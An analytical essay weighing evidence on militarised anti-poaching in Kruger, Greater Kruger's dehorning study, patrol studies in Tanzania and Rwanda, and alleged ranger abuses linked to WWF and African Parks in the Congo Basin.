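Dickman and colleagues say that at least 150 to 200 suspected poachers died in shootings in Kruger between 2011 and 2016, a figure they took from a 2016 paper by Mark Shaw and Julian Rademeyer. Lunstrum gives a higher count of more than 300 for roughly the five years to 2013, and in September 2015 Mozambique's former president Joaquim Chissano put the number of Mozambicans killed in the park since 2010 at nearly 500. The three figures are hard to reconcile, even though the first is a minimum. Massé and colleagues note that SANParks disputes outside estimates but won't release its own. SANParks publishes a count of dead rhinos, so it could presumably also publish the number of people killed.

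SANParks denies having a shoot-on-sight policy. Jooste told Hübschle that shooting to kill would not solve the problem and would "demean and degrade who and what we are". He ranked the conviction of a ranger second among his five main risks, after a ranger's death. A legal team toured the park twice a year and acted out the rules of engagement with the rangers. He said the police open a file immediately after a fatal shooting and refer it to the National Prosecuting Authority.

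That is a better check, at least on paper, than the one in Assam, where no court can consider charges against a guard until the state government agrees. Dickman and colleagues doubt it is enough. They say there is considerable evidence of shooting on sight in practice, and one of them observed that it was not uncommon for rangers to shoot suspects who posed little or no immediate threat.

Jooste's own figures are some evidence for his side. In his first four years, rangers arrested more than 1,000 people, at least five for every death by the lowest count of deaths and perhaps two by the highest. Rangers who shot everyone on sight would not have made that many arrests. The rangers also confiscated more than 300 weapons, about one for every three people arrested, which suggests that many of the people they met had no gun.

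By 2017, poachers had not killed a Kruger ranger in ten years. Jooste attributed this to discipline, training and "amazing grace". As at Kaziranga, such a lopsided toll could reflect the rangers' skill or one-sided shootings. The rangers still faced real danger. A senior ranger told Lunstrum that his colleagues had arrested poachers carrying pistols and, once, a hand grenade, neither of which is useful for hunting rhinos.

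### Raids in Justicia and Huntingdon

The geographer Mbuelo Laura Mashau surveyed Justicia and Huntingdon, two villages on Kruger's South African boundary, for research published in 2022. Mashau chose respondents by systematic random sampling, which normally means approaching people at a fixed interval along a list or route. Interviewers questioned them in person, using a questionnaire with both fixed and open questions.

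Schramski, Oluka and Ngwenya report in *The War on Poaching Has Gone Full Tech Dystopia* that 88.7% of respondents in Justicia and 98.7% in Huntingdon described armed raids on homes, in which security personnel ransacked the house for animal parts. Between 95.4% and 100% said security forces beat or tortured anyone they suspected of poaching. Some said raiders tortured suspects by tying their genitals with elastic bands. In Huntingdon, every respondent said suspected poachers were killed inside the park. Residents also described helicopters flying so low that they shook roofs and woke children, which people took as a sign that a raid was coming.

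People know at first hand whether armed men have searched their house, and the random sampling makes it unlikely that Mashau happened to interview the only few families who had been raided. Even if many respondents were counting raids on relatives or neighbours, raids must have been common in both villages. But the percentages don't show when the raids took place, how often, or which force carried them out, and Schramski and colleagues don't say how many people Mashau interviewed. South African law allows some searches without a warrant, so a raid could have been lawful, but it doesn't allow torture under any circumstances.

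The answers about killings are different, because few villagers can have seen a ranger shoot someone deep inside the park. A version of the story from the Pulitzer Center describes respondents as "being aware" of such things, which is a weaker claim than having seen them. The respondents' unanimity is good evidence of what people in Huntingdon believe about rangers, but it can't establish how many people died or whether any of them were trying to surrender. The belief still matters, because someone who holds it is unlikely to phone the park about a poacher next door.

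A spokesperson for Kruger told Schramski and colleagues that SANParks was "not aware of these allegations" and that its jurisdiction stopped at the park boundary. The point about jurisdiction may well be fair, since Jooste had said in 2017 that only the police could make arrests outside the park, and police or soldiers may have carried out most of the raids. It is harder to accept that SANParks was unaware of the allegations. Jooste and Ferreira write that SANParks investigators supplied evidence that helped the police arrest more than a thousand people in and around Kruger between 2012 and 2017, so the agency was closely involved in policing the area. Duffy and colleagues had also described home raids in a leading conservation journal in 2019.

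### Whether force leads to more force

Lunstrum argues that Kruger was in an arms race in which poachers arrived with better weapons and tactics, rangers and soldiers matched them, and poachers responded in turn. Duffy and colleagues argue more broadly that people in conflict zones come to see armed rangers as one more armed group, and that this is difficult to reverse once it starts.

Jooste replies that the poachers started the militarisation. He told Hübschle that if militarised poaching stopped tomorrow, his rangers would go back to spending 90% of their time on conservation. He and Ferreira add that poachers now do much of their hunting at night, which they did not do when the surge started, so rangers needed night-vision equipment and better weapons.

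The move to night hunting fits both accounts. Poachers may have started hunting at night because rangers had become better at catching them by day, as Lunstrum's model predicts. But that doesn't mean rangers should have held back, since poachers were already killing hundreds of rhinos a year. Nobody has shown what weapons poachers would have carried if Kruger had kept its old ranger force. South Africa is also not at war, whereas most of the evidence that armed conservation feeds a wider conflict comes from countries that are.

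### Whether it turned neighbours into enemies

Duffy and colleagues say the raids and use of informers around Kruger resemble the methods of the apartheid state, including the combination of favours and intimidation. They argue that this will alienate people whose support conservation needs. Jooste and Ferreira respond to this charge at greater length than to any other.

By the end of 2017, SANParks investigators knew of about 7,500 people directly involved in poaching rhinos and elephants in Kruger. Jooste and Ferreira assume that each has a household of three or four and fifteen friends, and estimate that enforcement might have alienated 135,000 to 142,500 people, about 4.5% of the 3.16 million residents of the neighbouring municipalities. Using the same method, they estimate that 7.0% to 7.4% of residents benefit from jobs connected with the park.

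The calculation assumes that enforcement affects only poachers and the people close to them. If Mashau's figures are even roughly right, raids affected almost everyone in some villages. The calculation also averages across three million people, many of whom live far from the fence, so it would not show if a few places were raided much more heavily than the rest.

They have better evidence from the 30 public meetings and 24 focus groups that SANParks held while revising its management plan. None of the 5,762 people who attended complained about rangers or law enforcement. Safety was the sixth most common concern, poaching was the eighth, and a request for more rangers was among the top 25. But people who are afraid of rangers might not say so at a meeting called by the rangers' employer. Jooste himself had told Hübschle that rangers were stared at, avoided or insulted when they went shopping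 near home, and he counted rejection by their communities among his five main risks.

Jooste and Ferreira also object that critics relied on interviews and selected quotations and did not test their hypothesis against alternatives. This objection has some merit, because people around Kruger had reasons to resent it long before 2012, including forced removals and decades in which it served mainly white visitors. A few angry interviews can't separate that resentment from anger about raids. Mashau's survey partly addresses the objection, because it used random sampling and statistics. But there was no earlier survey to compare it with, so it can't show that attitudes got worse. It also found that the lack of benefits from the park contributed to people's hostility, which supports the view that militarization was one cause among several.

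Some neighbours welcome the security. A community leader near the park told Schramski and colleagues that it had made some residents feel "safer and freer". Jooste and Ferreira had suggested that disrupting poaching gangs might also reduce other crime. The same leader complained that the authorities question and release suspects without telling the community anything. His remarks don't contradict Mashau's findings, because people can want protection from criminals and still object to how the police and rangers behave.

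### What it did to rangers' work

The two sides largely agree on how rangers' duties have changed. Duffy and colleagues take their figure, that rangers spend 90% of their time on law enforcement, from SANParks' own staff. One of their sources is *A Review of the Impact of Militarisation* by Annecke and Masubelele (2016), who worked for the agency. Hunting poachers leaves rangers less time to monitor animals and landscapes. Duffy and colleagues also report rising rates of post-traumatic stress disorder among Kruger's rangers, many of whom had not signed up for combat. Park managers were under pressure too, because the agency judged their performance mainly by the number of rhinos killed per day.

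Haupt's (2022) anthropology thesis on field rangers describes the same shift away from broader conservation duties. Jooste and Ferreira reply that law enforcement was always central to a ranger's job and that poaching has only changed its emphasis. Going from 10% to 90% is more than a change of emphasis. Jooste was franker with Hübschle, conceding that the approach had harmed conservation and had severely harmed rangers and their families. He had arranged for a psychiatrist to work with rangers and for counselling after every violent incident. His real defence is that the alternative was losing the rhinos.

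### Money and causes

The US Fish and Wildlife Service spent more than $100 million on fighting wildlife trafficking around the world between 2002 and 2018. According to Schramski and colleagues, the geographers Francis Massé and Jared Margulies found that over 90% of it went to law enforcement and the management of protected areas. Critics say this leaves too little for remedies that would reduce poaching at its source. Management includes more than armed enforcement, so the share spent on force was lower than 90%, but less than 10% was left for anything outside these two categories.

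Jooste called anti-poaching a multi-million-rand cost to protect a multi-billion-dollar asset. In 2017 he also challenged anyone to show him one community or demand-reduction project that would decrease poaching before 2020, and he doubted that "selling beads at the gate" would make a difference. The question was reasonable for someone losing rhinos every week, but slow remedies were bound to fail his test, because reducing poverty around Kruger or changing what people buy in Vietnam would take longer than three years.

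Duffy and colleagues think that enforcement treats a symptom, while poverty, inequality and old grievances about land keep leading more people to poach. Jooste mostly agreed, saying that law enforcement alone could not succeed and that many poachers joined because they had no alternative. The profits also attracted people. Hübschle, who first went to Mozambique to study wildlife crime in 2012, told Daily Maverick (2024) that a year later the profits were visible in one of the communities there.

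Both sides accept that force can at most gain time for other measures, but they disagree about whether anyone was using that time. Duffy and Masse use Kruger as an example of enforcement becoming the first resort when it should have been the last. Jooste could point to school visits, work for local businesses and compensation for land claims, but admitted that most business ventures around the park were too small to interest a funder. He said he did not want the intervention to last another 20 or 30 years. The critics' best point is that nobody had set a condition for ending it.

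### Better relations, then the aid cuts

Relations with neighbours did improve. Hübschle, who has studied the area for many years and does not defend the general's methods, told Schramski and colleagues that there had been "a marked improvement with regards to community engagement", but added that the security infrastructure was still there. *The green panopticon* describes how, in Ngwenya, the Black Mambas, a private anti-poaching unit in the reserves around Kruger, watch a live map that tags every vehicle crossing the perimeter and stores its licence plate, time and position. A woman who lives nearby told Schramski and colleagues that she now wonders whether driving to a meeting about land rights will get her plate flagged.

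In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the American foreign aid agency. The US Fish and Wildlife Service then requested no money for its Multinational Species Conservation Fund in 2026. The fund had paid out millions of dollars a year for African elephants and rhinos. Schramski and colleagues traced about $77 million in conservation grants to Uganda between January 2020 and June 2025, most of it American. They count about $60 million of that as funding that ended. Uganda's government has requested about $3 million for a helicopter and $8.4 million for electric fences around two parks, compared with $3 million to compensate people harmed by wild animals.

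Hübschle says the cuts increased the emphasis on armed enforcement around Kruger, even though a lot of American money had gone into it. By her account, donors stopped paying for programmes in education, social welfare and community work, and "there has been a focus on hard power [now]". This is probably because rangers, vehicles and cameras have other backers, including the state and private reserves, whereas a village education project may have only one grant. Her account is an expert's judgement, and SANParks' budgets would be needed to measure the shift.

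Massé, one of the sharper critics of militarized conservation, told Schramski and colleagues that American money had at least gone to public institutions such as the police and the courts. Without it, he expects parks to turn again to private security companies, which are less accountable. Jooste had been wary of this too, telling Hübschle in 2017 that handing anti-poaching work to private military companies "smacks of mercenaries".

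## Greater Kruger: whether enforcement reduced poaching

Jooste defended armed enforcement by arguing that it kept rhinos alive while slower remedies took effect. Kuiper, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) provide the best test of that claim so far in *Dehorning reduces rhino poaching*. They collected records from 11 reserves in Greater Kruger (the national park, a second state reserve and nine private ones), and rhinos can move freely between them. From 2017 to 2023 poachers killed 1,985 rhinos there, about 6.5% of the population each year. That is nearly twice the 3.5% that Ferreira and colleagues think an African rhino population can withstand.

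The reserves had more than 500 anti-poaching rangers at any time, and over the seven years they used 92 dogs, installed 671 cameras and gave staff 5,562 lie-detector tests. They spent at least $74 million on protection between 2017 and 2021, or about $3,120 per rhino per year (cost figures were not available for the last two years). These measures helped to produce more than 700 arrests, roughly one for every three rhinos killed. Yet the researchers found no statistical evidence that rangers, dogs, access controls or cameras reduced poaching, although sawing off the rhinos' horns did reduce it.

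This result was awkward for some of the people who produced it. Reserve managers proposed the study, and several are co-authors, as is Sam Ferreira, who defended Kruger's enforcement with Jooste in 2018.

### How the study separated dehorning from enforcement

Nobody ran an experiment, and managers used many measures at once, so if poaching fell after a reserve bought cameras, the cause might have been the dogs it bought the same year. Kuiper and colleagues took the poaching rate in each reserve in each quarter, at most 308 data points, and scored how intensively the reserve was using each of 11 measures at the time. They then used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how poaching changes with one measure while holding the others constant.

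The model also includes a separate baseline for each reserve and each year, because a reserve near the Mozambican border may lose more rhinos than one further away whatever its managers do, and a rise in the price of horn may affect every reserve at once. The baselines account for much of this variation, so the estimates rely mainly on reserves changing their methods at different times. If one reserve dehorns its rhinos in 2019 and another waits until 2022, poaching in the second reserve between those years gives some idea of what would have happened in the first without dehorning.

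With 11 measures, one or two might look effective by chance, so the researchers used a version of the model that pulls weak estimates towards zero. That could hide a small real effect, but they got the same result when they removed this feature.

The researchers also tested dehorning by itself. Seven reserves had dehorned almost all their rhinos within a month or two: two reserves in early 2019, two in late 2019 and three in mid-2022. The researchers looked for a sudden drop in poaching at that point, after allowing for any existing trend. None of the other measures changed abruptly at the same time. An outside event might have coincided with one of these dates, but outside events are unlikely to have coincided with all three.

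### What they found

In the model with all 11 measures, dehorning every rhino on a reserve cut poaching by about 75%. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between 57% and 87% (the 95% credible interval). The test on the seven reserves gave a 78% fall, but its interval ran from 38% to 92%, so the true effect could be about half that. Poachers also entered the reserves less often after dehorning, which suggests that many had stopped trying.

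Dehorning is cheap, at about $570 per rhino. A vet sedates the animal and cuts off both horns with a chainsaw. The reserves dehorned 2,284 rhinos and spent about 1.2% of the $74 million on it. (At $570 each, 2,284 operations would come to about 1.8%. The difference is presumably because the spending figures stop in 2021.) Kuiper and colleagues estimate that dehorning saved between 70 and 134 rhinos in the following twelve months, at a median cost of $7,133 per rhino saved.

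For the other ten measures, the credible intervals all included zero. Higher total spending went with slightly less poaching, but the correlation was weak.

Kruger National Park itself was not one of the seven reserves behind the 78% figure because it dehorned its rhinos gradually. After dehorning, poaching losses there fell by a little over half, from 7.5% to 3.4% of the population a year, which is about the level a population can bear.

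### Why this doesn't show that enforcement failed

An interval that includes zero can also include a large benefit. Showing that cameras do nothing would require a narrow interval around zero, which Kuiper and colleagues don't claim to have. They say their results are compatible with every measure having helped, and that the study may have had a poor chance of detecting a real effect (low power) in such sparse and messy data.

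Jasper Eikelboom, a wildlife ecologist at Wageningen University, objected in Science News' *Preemptively cutting rhinos’ horns cuts poaching* that ranger patrols were probably going on extensively throughout the study, which makes their effect difficult to compare with that of dehorning. A reserve could go from almost no dehorned rhinos to almost all dehorned in two months, but nobody ran the equivalent test for rangers by withdrawing them all from a reserve and counting the rhinos poached. The data can therefore suggest whether somewhat more patrolling helped, but not what would have happened without any.

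Managers also tend to put rangers and cameras where they expect poachers. Places with heavy enforcement therefore often have heavy poaching, and a statistical model can fail to detect a real benefit from enforcement. Giving each reserve its own baseline only partly solves this, because the threat to a reserve changes over time.

The researchers don't want to abolish patrols. They think that if the reserves had only dehorned their rhinos, poachers would probably have kept coming for the stumps, since they would have run no risk. A manager could reasonably conclude from the study that the next million dollars should go on something other than more cameras, but not that ranger patrols should end.

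Even so, defenders of enforcement can't simply dismiss the result, because the same data were good enough to detect the effect of dehorning. Anyone who justifies the deaths and house raids around Kruger by the number of rhinos saved needs positive evidence that enforcement saved them, and the most thorough study of the area has not found it.

### Why the arrests may not have deterred poachers

Kuiper and colleagues weigh the gain from poaching against the expected punishment, as in the deterrence argument for Kaziranga, and give several reasons why the punishment stayed too low to deter poaching. They drew these reasons from earlier research and from workshops and interviews with managers, but didn't test them separately in the model.

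Demand for horn keeps the reward high, and because of inequality, syndicates can replace arrested poachers with others willing to take the risk. Corrupt staff can tell poachers where the rangers and cameras are. The reserves dismissed 129 employees after they failed lie-detector tests. Corruption in the police and courts helps those who are caught, suspects often get bail, and some offenders have been arrested repeatedly. Raising the chance of arrest enough to deter poachers might also cost far too much in an area this size.

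Many of the measures did what managers bought them to do. Cameras with AI software detected many poachers, and tracking dogs and aircraft helped rangers arrest several hundred. But most detections and arrests happen after poachers have entered a reserve, when a rhino may already be dead and a confrontation may kill someone.

Dehorning doesn't depend on catching poachers, so informers can't undermine it by telling them how to avoid cameras. The loss of reward is also certain, whereas arrest and conviction are not, and the researchers cite work in behavioural economics suggesting that people respond more to outcomes that are certain. In the University of Oxford's *Study finds dehorning rhinos drastically reduces poaching*, co-author E.J. Milner-Gulland says conservationists should look for ways to make poaching less profitable, not only riskier. That is harder for most other species, because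 animals such as pangolins can't have their scales removed and then be released.

### Parks where patrols seem to have worked

In 2006, Ray Hilborn and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about patrols in Tanzania's Serengeti National Park. Researchers had blamed earlier losses of buffalo, elephants and black rhinos on a halt to anti-poaching work during an economic decline. According to Mongabay's *Anti-poaching patrols paying off for safari wildlife in Tanzania* (2006), Hilborn's team found that enforcement had reduced poaching since the mid-1980s and that the herds were growing again.

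Hilborn's team measured poaching by arrests per patrol, adapting a method that fisheries scientists use to estimate fish stocks from the catch per boat. The arrest records went back to 1957, but the *Systematic review of situational prevention methods for crime against species* notes that patrol records existed only for some years. Arrests per patrol can also fall because poachers have become better at hiding.

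Unlike Greater Kruger, the Serengeti had a period with very little enforcement that can be compared with later years. But it is only one park, and other things changed besides enforcement. Young, Gerber and D'Agrosa objected that the herds might have started to grow because a drought had ended. They also pointed out that managers need to know how much patrolling is enough, which is close to the question that matters in Greater Kruger.

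In *Are ranger patrols effective in reducing poaching-related threats within protected areas?* (2018), Moore, Mulindahabi and colleagues had far more variation in patrol visits to study. They divided Rwanda's Nyungwe National Park into 1,169 cells of up to one square kilometre and used ten years of ranger records, covering 17,785 patrols. The number of visits to a cell in a year ranged from none to 87. Rangers recorded 39,463 signs of poaching, including snares, poachers' camps and arrests.

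A ranger who passes through a cell and sees no snare may have missed one. Moore and colleagues used repeat visits to estimate how often this happened, and found that a patrol had only about a 10% chance of detecting poaching in a cell where it was occurring. The raw count of poaching signs rose from 2,759 in 2006 to 9,473 in 2015, as rangers patrolled more and found more of what was there. But the estimated share of cells with poaching, corrected for missed detections, fell from 69% to 58% by 2016. The researchers concede that each affected cell might have contained more snares by the end, which would make the improvement smaller than it looks.

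More patrols made poaching more likely to disappear from a cell. A cell with poaching one year had a 7% chance of being free of it the next with no patrol visits, 20% with 20 visits and 57% with 50. But poaching appeared in cells that had been free of it about 40% of the time, and the number of patrols had no discernible effect on that rate.

If the rates at which poaching appears in and disappears from cells stay constant, the share of cells with poaching settles at the rate of appearance divided by the sum of the two rates. By rough calculation, that share would be 85% with no patrols and 67% with 20 visits a year. Even with 50 visits, far more than the average of about 11, it would be 41%. The pattern suggests that rangers reduced poaching more by clearing snares than by deterring hunters from setting them, although poaching was less likely to appear in cells close to ranger posts, which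 is some evidence of deterrence.

Nyungwe's poachers are also very different from Kruger's. Most set home-made snares for small antelope and giant rats, and those who carry weapons usually carry spears, according to Mongabay (2025). A snare may stay in place for days, so a patrol can remove it before it catches anything, while a rhino poacher can kill the animal and leave within minutes. Hunting for food also earns so little that a modest risk of arrest might deter people. These differences can't be the whole explanation, since the Serengeti study included rhinos. Assam, Kaziranga's state, also had no known rhino poaching in 2025, which India Today NE's *Assam* credits largely to intelligence and enforcement. But patrols that work against snares in Rwanda may do little against a syndicate with an informer in the ranger force.

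### The limits of dehorning, and poaching in 2025 and 2026

Poachers killed 111 dehorned rhinos during the Greater Kruger study, 107 of them in Kruger National Park in 2022 and 2023. A vet has to leave 5 to 15 centimetres of horn at the base, and the rest grows back, so the reserves aimed to dehorn each rhino again about every 18 months. Kruger fell behind in those two years, when only 50% to 55% of its rhinos had been dehorned in the previous 18 months, and poachers killed horned and dehorned animals at similar rates. The University of Oxford says the poaching of dehorned rhinos became a growing problem in 2024 and 2025.

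Dehorning may also send poachers elsewhere. In 2022 the environment minister, Barbara Creecy, said that poaching was moving from Kruger to private reserves and KwaZulu-Natal, according to the South African Government's *Forestry, Fisheries and Environment on rhino poached in South Africa*. KwaZulu-Natal's Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park lost 198 rhinos in 2024. Its managers began a dehorning programme that year, and losses fell to 63 in 2025. Kruger's losses almost doubled over the same period, and conservationists quoted in Africanews' *Rhino poaching in South Africa's Kruger park doubles despite national drop* (2026) suggest that the poachers had returned there.

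| Period | Rhinos poached in South Africa | Of which in Kruger |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 420 | 88 |
| 2025 | 352 | 175 |
| January to August 2025 | 248 | 123 |
| January to August 2026 | 230 | 114 |

The annual figures come from the South African Government and the eight-month ones from the Mail & Guardian. *Rhino poaching continues to decline under DA leadership* (de Blocq, 2026), a statement from a party that claims credit for the fall, gives the 2023 national total as 499. The country also has fewer rhinos left to poach. *S. Africa's rhino conservation gains highlight need for sustained protection, says expert* (Ncube, 2026) gives official figures of 20,711 in 2010 and 14,389 in 2024. But the population grew by 4.9% in 2025, when poachers killed 2.2% of it, so scarcity alone doesn't explain the recent improvement.

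If poachers moved from one park to another, dehorning would save fewer rhinos nationally than the local results suggest. Some of the benefit seems real, since the national poaching total kept falling and poaching across Greater Kruger was lower when managers had dehorned more rhinos. It is unclear how much of Hluhluwe-iMfolozi's improvement came from dehorning, because the park also added cameras and sensors and reorganised its anti-poaching units. Dumisani Zwane, who manages game capture for the provincial conservation authority, says in Global Times' *Smart technology strengthens rhino protection at South Africa's historic reserve* that dehorning is "not a silver bullet". The park now repeats dehorning every year.

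Until now poachers have usually been able to find a rhino with a full horn nearby. Eikelboom asks what will happen if managers dehorn almost every rhino in southern Africa. Poachers might go back to killing as many as before, for the stumps. In September 2026 poachers killed a dehorned cow and her two-year-old calf at Kariega, a private reserve that had not recorded a poaching incident since 2012. The head of the reserve's foundation said that "any amount of horn seems to be worth the kill" (Nkosi, 2026, *Rhino cow, calf poached in heartbreaking attack at Kariega reserve*).

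## The Congo Basin: ranger forces funded or run by conservation organisations

In the Congo Basin, the rainforest region of Central Africa, charities with foreign donors pay for much of the enforcement and in some parks direct it, whereas the guards at Kaziranga and the rangers in Kruger work for the state. A charity can acquire enforcement power by paying, training or equipping government rangers, as WWF has done, or by taking over management of the park, as the South African organisation African Parks does. The difference matters when a ranger beats or kills someone, because a charity that only supports rangers can say that it never commanded them.

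### WWF and the state's rangers

In 2019 BuzzFeed News reported that WWF had funded and equipped anti-poaching forces in Africa and Asia whose members were accused of beating, torturing, raping and killing scores of people. In response, WWF commissioned an Independent Panel of Experts led by Navi Pillay, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. WWF published the panel's full report, *Embedding Human Rights in Nature Conservation*, in November 2020.

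The panel found no evidence that WWF staff had directed, joined in or encouraged any abuse, a finding that WWF calls important on its *Independent Review* page. In its press release, WWF (2020) attributed the reported abuses to "some government rangers". But the panel also found that WWF had fallen well short of its own human rights commitments. According to *Excusing conservation wrongs?* (2020), a joint statement by Rainforest Foundation UK and other groups, the panel found that over several years and in several countries, WWF had failed to do enough to prevent alleged murders, rapes and torture by guards it supported, to respond to the allegations, or to provide a remedy. The groups complained that the panel had nevertheless avoided assigning blame.

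WWF says its staff acted when people raised concerns, so it knew of the problem, and the dispute is over whether they did enough. Forest Peoples Programme, which campaigns for forest communities, quotes the panel on a 2019 investigation in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) that found "widespread allegations of extremely grave abuses by ecoguards and army personnel", including multiple murders and rapes. (Ecoguard is the usual word for a ranger in the region.) The investigation followed heavy media attention. Forest Peoples Programme adds that WWF had carried out few of the remedies it promised.

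In its account of the DRC, the panel also mentions expected resistance from ICCN, the state conservation agency. This is a difficulty for a funder, which can't discipline another employer's guards and may lose access to a park if it offends the government. If it stops paying, the guards will probably still be there, with less training and fewer outsiders watching. But a charity that can't investigate the guards it funds could at least have made its funding conditional on being allowed to investigate them.

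The panel made similar recommendations. Those listed in WWF's management response (2020) include writing human rights commitments into agreements with governments, checking for risks to people (due diligence) and hiring more staff with relevant expertise. Accountability Counsel's *Independent Panel Reports On WWF And Makes Case For Accountability* (2020) highlights the call for an effective complaints mechanism through which communities could obtain redress. WWF accepted the recommendations, and its *Human Rights and the Environment Report 2023* (2024) uses 15 case studies to describe its progress, though this is a self-assessment.

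The pandemic stopped the panel from visiting the places where the abuses had allegedly happened, according to *WWF Admitted "Sorrow" Over Human Rights Abuses*, an article reposted by the blogger plawiuk (2020). The panel's findings are therefore stronger on how WWF handled complaints than on whether a particular guard committed a particular crime. But WWF published the full 160-page report, so critics could check WWF's account of it. Minority Rights Group's *Violent Conservation* is an "alternative executive summary" of the report.

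### What a management contract hands over

African Parks goes well beyond funding and manages protected areas itself. According to its 2025 annual report, it runs 24 of them in 13 countries, covering more than 20 million hectares, about ten times the area of Kruger. It aims to manage 30 areas and 30 million hectares by 2030. Mongabay's *A thin green line* (2025) puts its force at 2,119 rangers, the largest in Africa, while African Parks' older *Park Protection* page puts it at just over 1,400. The annual report records 310,185 ranger days on patrol in 2025, or about 146 per ranger if Mongabay's total is right.

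This arrangement is called delegated management. The government still owns the park and sets policy, while African Parks takes over all the management under a contract that often lasts 10 to 25 years. Each park has its own legal entity and a local board that includes government representatives. But African Parks' main board in Johannesburg approves each park's business plan and budget, sets its operating procedures and appoints its managers.

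Mongabay reports that African Parks employs rangers directly in some countries, while in others they are formally government employees under its day-to-day command. The rangers work under national law and the organisation's own procedures. At Nyungwe in Rwanda, the charity's 93 armed rangers make about 100 arrests a year and hand the suspects to the Rwandan authorities for prosecution. Sentences can be harsh. One woman told Mongabay that her husband got five years in prison over a dead duiker, a small antelope.

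Governments have good reasons to sign with African Parks, which spent $164 million in 2025 and received only 3% of its income from what it calls local government funding. It also reports that by 2020 Garamba, in the north-east of the DRC, was no longer losing elephants to poachers or rangers in clashes with them. The park had fewer than 600 elephants in 2019 and has almost 1,000 now. These are the organisation's own figures, and it acknowledges that the region also became more stable. Some of its teams are unarmed, such as those at Chinko in the Central African Republic that direct herders to agreed cattle routes.

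A contract to run a park can also involve a charity in a war. In July 2024 jihadist fighters killed five African Parks rangers in W National Park in Benin. Sources told Mongabay that the attack was on an army outpost, and African Parks referred questions about it to the Beninese military. African Parks has denied that its rangers act as a counter-terrorism unit. A researcher at the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, has received several reports that the rangers shoot cattle to keep herders out, which African Parks also denies. Benin tightly controls access to the area, so it is hard for outsiders to check either account.

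### Odzala-Kokoua and the Baka

African Parks has managed Odzala-Kokoua National Park in the Republic of Congo since 2010. About 30,000 people live in 54 villages in and around the park. Five of the villages are entirely Baka, an Indigenous people, and another twelve are partly Baka. According to Mongabay's *African Parks acknowledges abuse by park staff in Congo* (2025), the park lies on land the Baka ancestrally used.

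The rules allow local people some access to the park, unlike the strictest fortress conservation. In the outer 10%, they have a right to live, gather plants and honey, and fish and hunt by traditional methods. The next 25% has tighter limits on hunting. The other 65% is a core zone that they may enter only with permission, given case by case. A Baka hunter who is hunting legally can therefore commit an offence by walking too far, and an armed eco-guard may be the first person to judge whether he has.

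In January 2024 the Daily Mail published allegations that eco-guards had beaten, tortured and raped Baka people who went into the forest. Mongabay's *African Parks vows to investigate allegations of abuse at Congolese park* (2024) reports that a Congolese civil society group had already accused rangers of "acts of torture" in 2022. African Parks says it learned of the allegations in 2023, from a letter that the advocacy group Survival International sent to an African Parks board member. If so, the people in charge of the park did not hear of, or did not recognise, a public accusation of torture for about a year.

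African Parks hired Omnia Strategy, a London law firm, to investigate this and any other incidents of the previous 15 years. In May 2025, after Omnia had finished, African Parks (2025) acknowledged that "in some incidents, human rights abuses have occurred" and said it deeply regretted the victims' suffering. It described the eco-guards as seconded (lent by another employer, presumably the Congolese state), but admitted that its own systems had been "insufficient for the level of responsibility given to us", particularly in its early years at the park.

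The statement omits the number of incidents, what the guards did and when. According to an Associated Press report in The Week's *Congo national park associated with Prince Harry acknowledges human rights abuses* (2025), the investigation uncovered torture, rape and forced displacement, which is more than African Parks has publicly confirmed. CP24's *African charity linked to Prince Harry admits abuses* (2025) more cautiously describes the rape and torture as reported, and notes that the organisation gave no details. Readers can be confident that abuses happened, because African Parks, which is responsible for the park, has acknowledged them, but not that Omnia confirmed each allegation reported in the press.

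African Parks has not published Omnia's report. It told Mongabay that, in Omnia's assessment, publication could expose victims, witnesses and eco-guards to reprisals. This is a serious concern in such small villages, where removing names might not hide who had spoken. But a count of the confirmed cases by type and year would identify hardly anyone. In *African Parks acknowledges multiple human rights violations* (2025), Rainforest Foundation UK criticised African Parks for withholding the findings and said it had commissioned the investigation only after the newspaper's story.

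### Complaints and donors since 2025

African Parks adopted all of Omnia's recommendations and started a programme, Project Bomoko, to carry them out. By the end of 2025 it had trained 15 managers to conduct investigations and added a rights committee to its main board. It had also built water points in 15 villages at Odzala. These matter for safety as well as health, because Indigenous people had sometimes gone into the park to find water. African Parks says two independent studies, one commissioned by a donor, found improvements at Odzala, including a better complaints system and greater respect for Indigenous peoples' rights.

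It has made less progress on holding the guards accountable and helping the victims. The annual report says that disciplinary proceedings against eight eco-guards have concluded, but gives no penalties alongside that figure. In May, African Parks promised a framework for compensating victims, but it was still unfinished at the end of the year. That year, the park paid 126 farmers a total of $28,572 for crops that wild animals had damaged.

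An external adviser on human rights and criminal justice now investigates allegations of serious misconduct, supervised by a panel of African judges and human rights specialists. This is an improvement on letting a park investigate its own guards. But the panel reports to the board of African Parks, and the adviser also trains its managers, so the adviser could have to investigate people whose training had failed. African Parks has promised to publish a report every year, which will be more useful if it includes the number of complaints, how many the panel upheld and what happened to the guards.

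Donors could insist on that, but African Parks has so many sources of income that one funder would find it hard to force a change by threatening to leave. Individuals and foundations provide just over half of its income, and institutional donors about 15%. When the American government cancelled its funding in 2025, African Parks lost more than $8 million from that year's budget, but it cut costs, found other money and kept all its staff. The cancellation had nothing to do with abuse. Several large donors acting together would have far more influence than one.

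### Whether African Parks acts like a state

African Parks commands armed rangers on land that governments own, so it can look like a state within the state. Olivier van Beemen, a Dutch investigative journalist who wrote a book about the organisation, collected testimony of excessive force at Garamba and at Liuwa Plain in Zambia. A former ranger at Liuwa Plain said he had beaten and tortured several suspects to make them confess. Van Beemen told Mongabay, "In all the parks I went to, I heard similar stories," and he doesn't think they can be dismissed as isolated incidents. African Parks called the allegations "deeply flawed" and the reporting biased. But it has acknowledged that its staff and vehicles were present in 2021 when an attempt to arrest a meat seller at a Zambian market left 26 people with shotgun wounds.

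Schramski and colleagues call African Parks' force a private army. The organisation also maintains roads, supports clinics and pays teachers, as people usually expect a state to do, often in places where the government does little. People who depend on an organisation for a clinic or a job may hesitate to accuse its guards. In Rwanda, a senior park official telephoned a reporter during an interview with former poachers to ask why nobody had told him about the visit.

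African Parks replies that it acts under national law, answers to governments and has independent oversight of complaints. The comparison with a state is imperfect, because African Parks can't pass laws or run courts. There is also no good evidence that state rangers would behave better, since the guards in the WWF cases worked for governments and the allegations in the DRC included soldiers. African Parks' chief executive, Peter Fearnhead, cites Omo National Park in Ethiopia as a warning of what can happen when the organisation leaves. He says that pressure from an advocacy organisation drove it out in 2008, and that sugar-cane plantations covered most of the park within years.

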